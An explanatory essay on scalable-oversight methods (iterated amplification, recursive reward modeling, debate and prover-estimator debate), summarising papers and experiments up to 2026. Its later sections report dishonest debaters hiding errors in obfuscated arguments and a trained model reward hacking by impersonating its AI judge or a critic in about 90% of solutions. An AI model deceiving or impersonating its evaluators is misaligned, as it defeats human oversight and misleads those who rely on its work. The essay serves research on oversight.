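Leike and colleagues defined depth differently for recursive reward modeling, by analogy with logic. With one agent, the problem has the form ∃x φ(x), "there is an x that passes the test φ", where the agent proposes x and the user checks it. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. With two agents, the form is ∃x∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x that passes for every y". A₂ proposes x, A₁ responds with y, and the user uses y to help judge x. Each further agent adds another "there is" or "for every". Nearly every statement that mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of these, so they thought the method might cover a very wide range of tasks.

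### From a human-level start to a superhuman system

Rice also wondered how iterated amplification could approximate HCH if the agents in HCH are human-level and the trained agents eventually become superhuman. Shah explained that "agent" had two meanings. The base agent is the human-level agent a scheme starts from, and the powerful agent is the whole system. In HCH, the powerful agent is the entire tree. In the other two schemes, it can be either the trained model or the small team that consults it. There, the powerful agent starts out no more capable than the base agent and approaches the capability of HCH as training continues.

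Rice returned to this in a separate LessWrong question in May 2020. He had assumed that a model trained to copy a human would be human-level after the first round, until Christiano explained that it would be better than people at some things and worse at others. Rice asked when the model would become at least human-level at nearly everything, what stopped this from happening in the first round, and how later rounds overcame that obstacle.

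To answer, Shah left out distillation and imagined amplification as extra time to think. The first system is Shah with a day to answer a question, and after *t* rounds he has 2ᵗ days. He compared this system with Rice, who gets one day. At the start, Shah does better than Rice on questions about the culture of Berkeley but worse on questions about the culture of Wikipedia. With enough time, Shah could learn what Rice knows. He couldn't say how many rounds this would take, but hoped that a period as long as Rice's life so far would be enough, which would take fourteen rounds for someone aged thirty. A trained model would also have uneven abilities. For instance, it would be worse at social reasoning if its training included too little of it. It would catch up only if the factored cognition hypothesis is true.

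Donald Hobson, who also answered, described how this might work for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody can collect 10,000 examples of people solving problems that hard, so the first model would learn from exam questions. A person with access to that model could then solve somewhat harder problems in an hour, and those solutions would train the next model. Hobson doubted that this process would reach a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem if the person had only average mathematical ability. Someone replied that the designers could choose an excellent mathematician and train them for the job.

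Rice still didn't see what amplification contributed to training. Shah said it gives the model better data. Rice thought it gave the model more data, because a human can write only so many answers to hard questions and an automated team could write many. But in the descriptions Rice had read, a human divided the questions, which would be slow. Shah insisted that the data must be better, because the amplified system has to be more competent than the model it contains, for example at writing speeches or playing chess. He agreed that one could keep training on more data from the original human, but expected alternating between better data and more data to be much more efficient.

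In the 2018 training loop, H's answers improve when H consults X, as Shah said. H′ then takes over from H and produces as many of these answers as training requires, which removes the bottleneck that worried Rice. H′ needs far fewer examples than X because it only has to learn how to divide questions and combine the replies.

### Recursive evaluation since 2018

Recursive reward modeling depends on people judging better when they have other evaluations to work from. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered a question directly. Others saw two answers and wrote a critique that ended with their own choice. Participants at the next level also saw two critiques, and so on.

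Accuracy on high-school mathematics rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% at a third level. On a difficult English test, it rose from 49% to 67%. But the later participants benefited from more people's work, so Wen and colleagues also compared them with a majority vote among people at lower levels that took about the same total effort. Most of the advantage then disappeared. A single question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, and critiques of critiques beat a vote among ordinary critiques by four points in mathematics, about three in visual puzzles and one or less in the other three subjects.

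They also gave people answers and critiques written by AI models, on questions where the models did better than the participants. In mathematics, people's accuracy rose from 44% alone to 69% when they critiqued the largest model's answers, compared with 63% for the model. People's accuracy was 70% at the next level and 66% at the one after that. Across both subjects and both models, people did better than the AI output they were judging in ten of twelve comparisons. This is encouraging for recursive reward modeling, although the gains did not grow steadily with depth.

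Models did much worse without people. In most cases, their critiques barely improved on their first answers or failed to match them. When a model with 14 billion parameters critiqued two answers, it reached the right answer 98% of the time if both were correct, 56% if one was, and 1% if neither was. It mostly repeated what it saw, and two further levels of critique made little difference. Leike and colleagues had worried that errors would accumulate in this way. However, these were small models from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Wen and colleagues also did not use the judgments to train anything, so they tested only the evaluation step and not the whole loop.

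Companies don't seem to use the full form of either iterated amplification or recursive reward modeling as their main way of training models now. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Wen and colleagues call the dominant approach to alignment, is the first step of recursive reward modeling, in which a person judges the outputs unaided. Wen and colleagues recommend training models to be better critics, which would supply the assistants needed for the next step.

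To train models to reason, companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for instance, whether the answer to a math problem is correct. In a recent LessWrong discussion about why they use this instead of iterated amplification, one commenter pointed out that in both methods the model takes a long time to work something out, then learns to do it faster. Christiano and colleagues had already noted a similar resemblance between iterated amplification and AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by searching for good moves and training a network to predict them. But AlphaZero could use the rules of the game to determine who won, whereas iterated amplification was meant for tasks that no program can check.

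## Debate and its dependence on factored cognition

Even a novice can tell who won a game of Go from the final score, without understanding the moves. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other over a question, and the hope is that a person can likewise tell who won without already knowing the answer.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the procedure:

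1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training teaches each to maximize its chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was still a good enough reply to Alaska. After training, a system can give its answer without a debate.

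Because the AIs choose the branches and a human gives only one verdict, debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where this is true.

### One path through the tree

Shah did not consider debate recursive. HCH works through a whole tree of subquestions, while a debate follows one path and leaves out whatever the debaters don't dispute.

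Irving and colleagues show the difference with prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). Alice states how many there are in total and how many are in the lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 40 rounds a single number remains, so the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. An HCH tree that used the same halvings would need about a trillion people on its bottom level.

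Shah is right that the debaters don't consult copies of themselves. Beth Barnes, who later tested debate with Christiano, drew a similar contrast between debate and iterated amplification in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. But each round of the prime-number debate is about the same kind of question over a smaller range, which is recursion in the ordinary sense. Irving and colleagues described both methods as recursive computations over trees.

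They also worked out which problems debate can solve by following a single path. They replaced the human with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the program answers questions alone, it can solve the problems in P. If an AI proposes an answer and the program checks it, together they can solve the problems in NP. Each further statement adds a "there is" or a "for every", as in recursive reward modeling. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves.

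This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge suits the problem and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Whether debate needs factored cognition

Shah also wrote that debate is unlikely to work if the factored cognition hypothesis is false, because it still depends on breaking thought into trees of smaller thoughts. Written out in full, the argument is:

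1. People want to use debate for questions whose answers they can't check unaided.
2. The judge's verdict is therefore reliable only if the dispute comes down to a statement the judge can check.
3. That statement settles the original question only if the judge can follow every step that connects the two.
4. The debaters can dispute any part of an answer, so every part needs steps like these, and together they form a tree.
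5. If factored cognition is false, some hard questions have no such tree.
6. On those questions, training may reward whichever debater is more persuasive.

Barnes and Christiano also connected debate to factored cognition in *Debate update* (2020). They hoped that much of what a model knows has a long supporting argument that people can understand one step at a time. They called this the factored cognition hypothesis and considered it roughly equivalent to saying that a large HCH tree could compute the answer.

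The argument proves less than Shah's wording suggests. His hypothesis covers every task, so one exception makes it false, but debate could still work on all the others. HCH also needs people to come up with the right subquestions. In a debate the AIs do that, and the judge only has to see that a missing passport rules out Bali. If there are 1,000 possible destinations and the judge can compare two at a time, a debate needs only two statements, because Bob can name a better place if there is one. An amplification tree that compares places in pairs needs ten levels. Irving and colleagues thought amplification could gain the same advantage by training the part that asks subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

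People therefore need to decompose a problem less to recognize a flaw than to build an answer, but there must still be an argument they can check. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument a layperson could verify. A physicist may trust an approach because it has worked on many similar problems, and debaters have no good way to show a judge that this trust is justified. Shah's claim is right about questions that depend on this kind of expert judgment.

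### Errors that nobody can find

Even if a judge can recognize a flaw, a debater has to find it first. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and they stopped several kinds of cheating. For example, a dishonest debater could say something vague and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, they let the opponent question the dishonest debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

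Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims it is, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can then split either range again.

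In formal logic, a debater can defend any false claim F by picking a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the second claim counts as true because its condition isn't met. The debater can split each claim in a similar way. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims and one error, so a judge who checks one claim at random will find the error about once in a thousand debates.

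The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might not be fooled by the RSA example, because testing whether a number is prime is clearly easier than factoring it. But for every physics question they studied, they could construct a false argument they couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

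In these cases people can check every step, as factored cognition requires, and debate still fails. The PSPACE result avoided the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. This is a severe limit because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short for an AI may be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, since a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

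### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the second debater an easier job. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to split further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if she is right. In earlier rounds, Bob's estimates for the next set of subclaims determine whether she is right, and in the last round a human judgment does.

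Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that subclaim into ten and hides the error again, his estimates will be off by about one point. She therefore gains very little by hiding errors that she can't find herself.

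An honest Alice wins if she knows the answer to every subclaim she raises and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing, for some small number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ = 4. A proof with ten essential steps has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step could mean there is always an error somewhere. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates for the studies and 1,000 for the proof.

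If an argument isn't stable, Bob can still defeat a false answer, but Alice may lose even with a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted this as the safer kind of failure. They suggested that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use debate for the rest. Three later coauthors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of their main theorem.

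The corrected theorem shows that a good Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so nobody can run it and training has to find him instead. The bound on his computation also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantees are about average rewards, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong. The protocol also doesn't deal with systematic errors in human judgment.

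Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages and found no steady improvement in either. The smallest model's estimates stayed around 60% accurate, and the prover hardly changed. They blamed a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in practice. But their models had only one to eight billion parameters, and the subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, so we can't infer much from their result about whether the protocol can handle them.

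### Experiments on judges and training

In the 2018 experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, which was a small neural network. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the judge recognized 59.4% from six random pixels. Later experiments with language had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from training models to debate.

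The main experiments of 2026 used AI models as judges too, so they don't directly test how well people judge debates. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one copy of a strong model solve a problem and another say whether the solution was right. A weaker model then judged the solution. They compared this with consultancy, in which the first copy defends its own solution without a critic.

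| Task | Debater / judge | Gain in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | 4.2 to 17.6 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 10.8 | 5.0 to 17.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 7.6 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 5.0 | 1.8 to 8.1 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 2.5 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |
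| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 1.3 | −0.4 to 3.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | −2.2 to 3.4 |

The last three gains could be due to chance. In those pairs, the judges tended to summarize arguments instead of checking them. Stronger judges may not have checked much either, since they did far worse when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspected that these judges were mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it. One commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is an assistant to the judge, so this isn't adversarial debate. Rebuttals after the first critique added nothing. The gains therefore support the idea that a judge can use a flaw someone else points out, but they don't show that long chains of argument work.

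Training is a harder test, because the debaters learn whatever wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah, (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticized it, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the rest.

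When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and soon about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. With Bob, her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two extra points because on tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when to stop training.

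Bob learned to fool the judge as well. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited his critiques to 150 words. In a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compared Bob to a highly motivated defense attorney. They didn't mind if he lied, because only Alice's first answer matters after training, but they worried that the word limit might stop him from explaining a subtle flaw. A rebuttal from Alice helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words.

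It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques made no significant difference. Rebuttals helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs. The main experiment had only 28 questions, and selection may be too weak a substitute for training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training Alice alone.

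Kenton and colleagues also noted that finding a flaw may not settle a debate about mathematics. A solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer, and the judge had to rule on the answer. Even after Bob exposed a mistake, the judge might have to solve the whole problem to know who should win.
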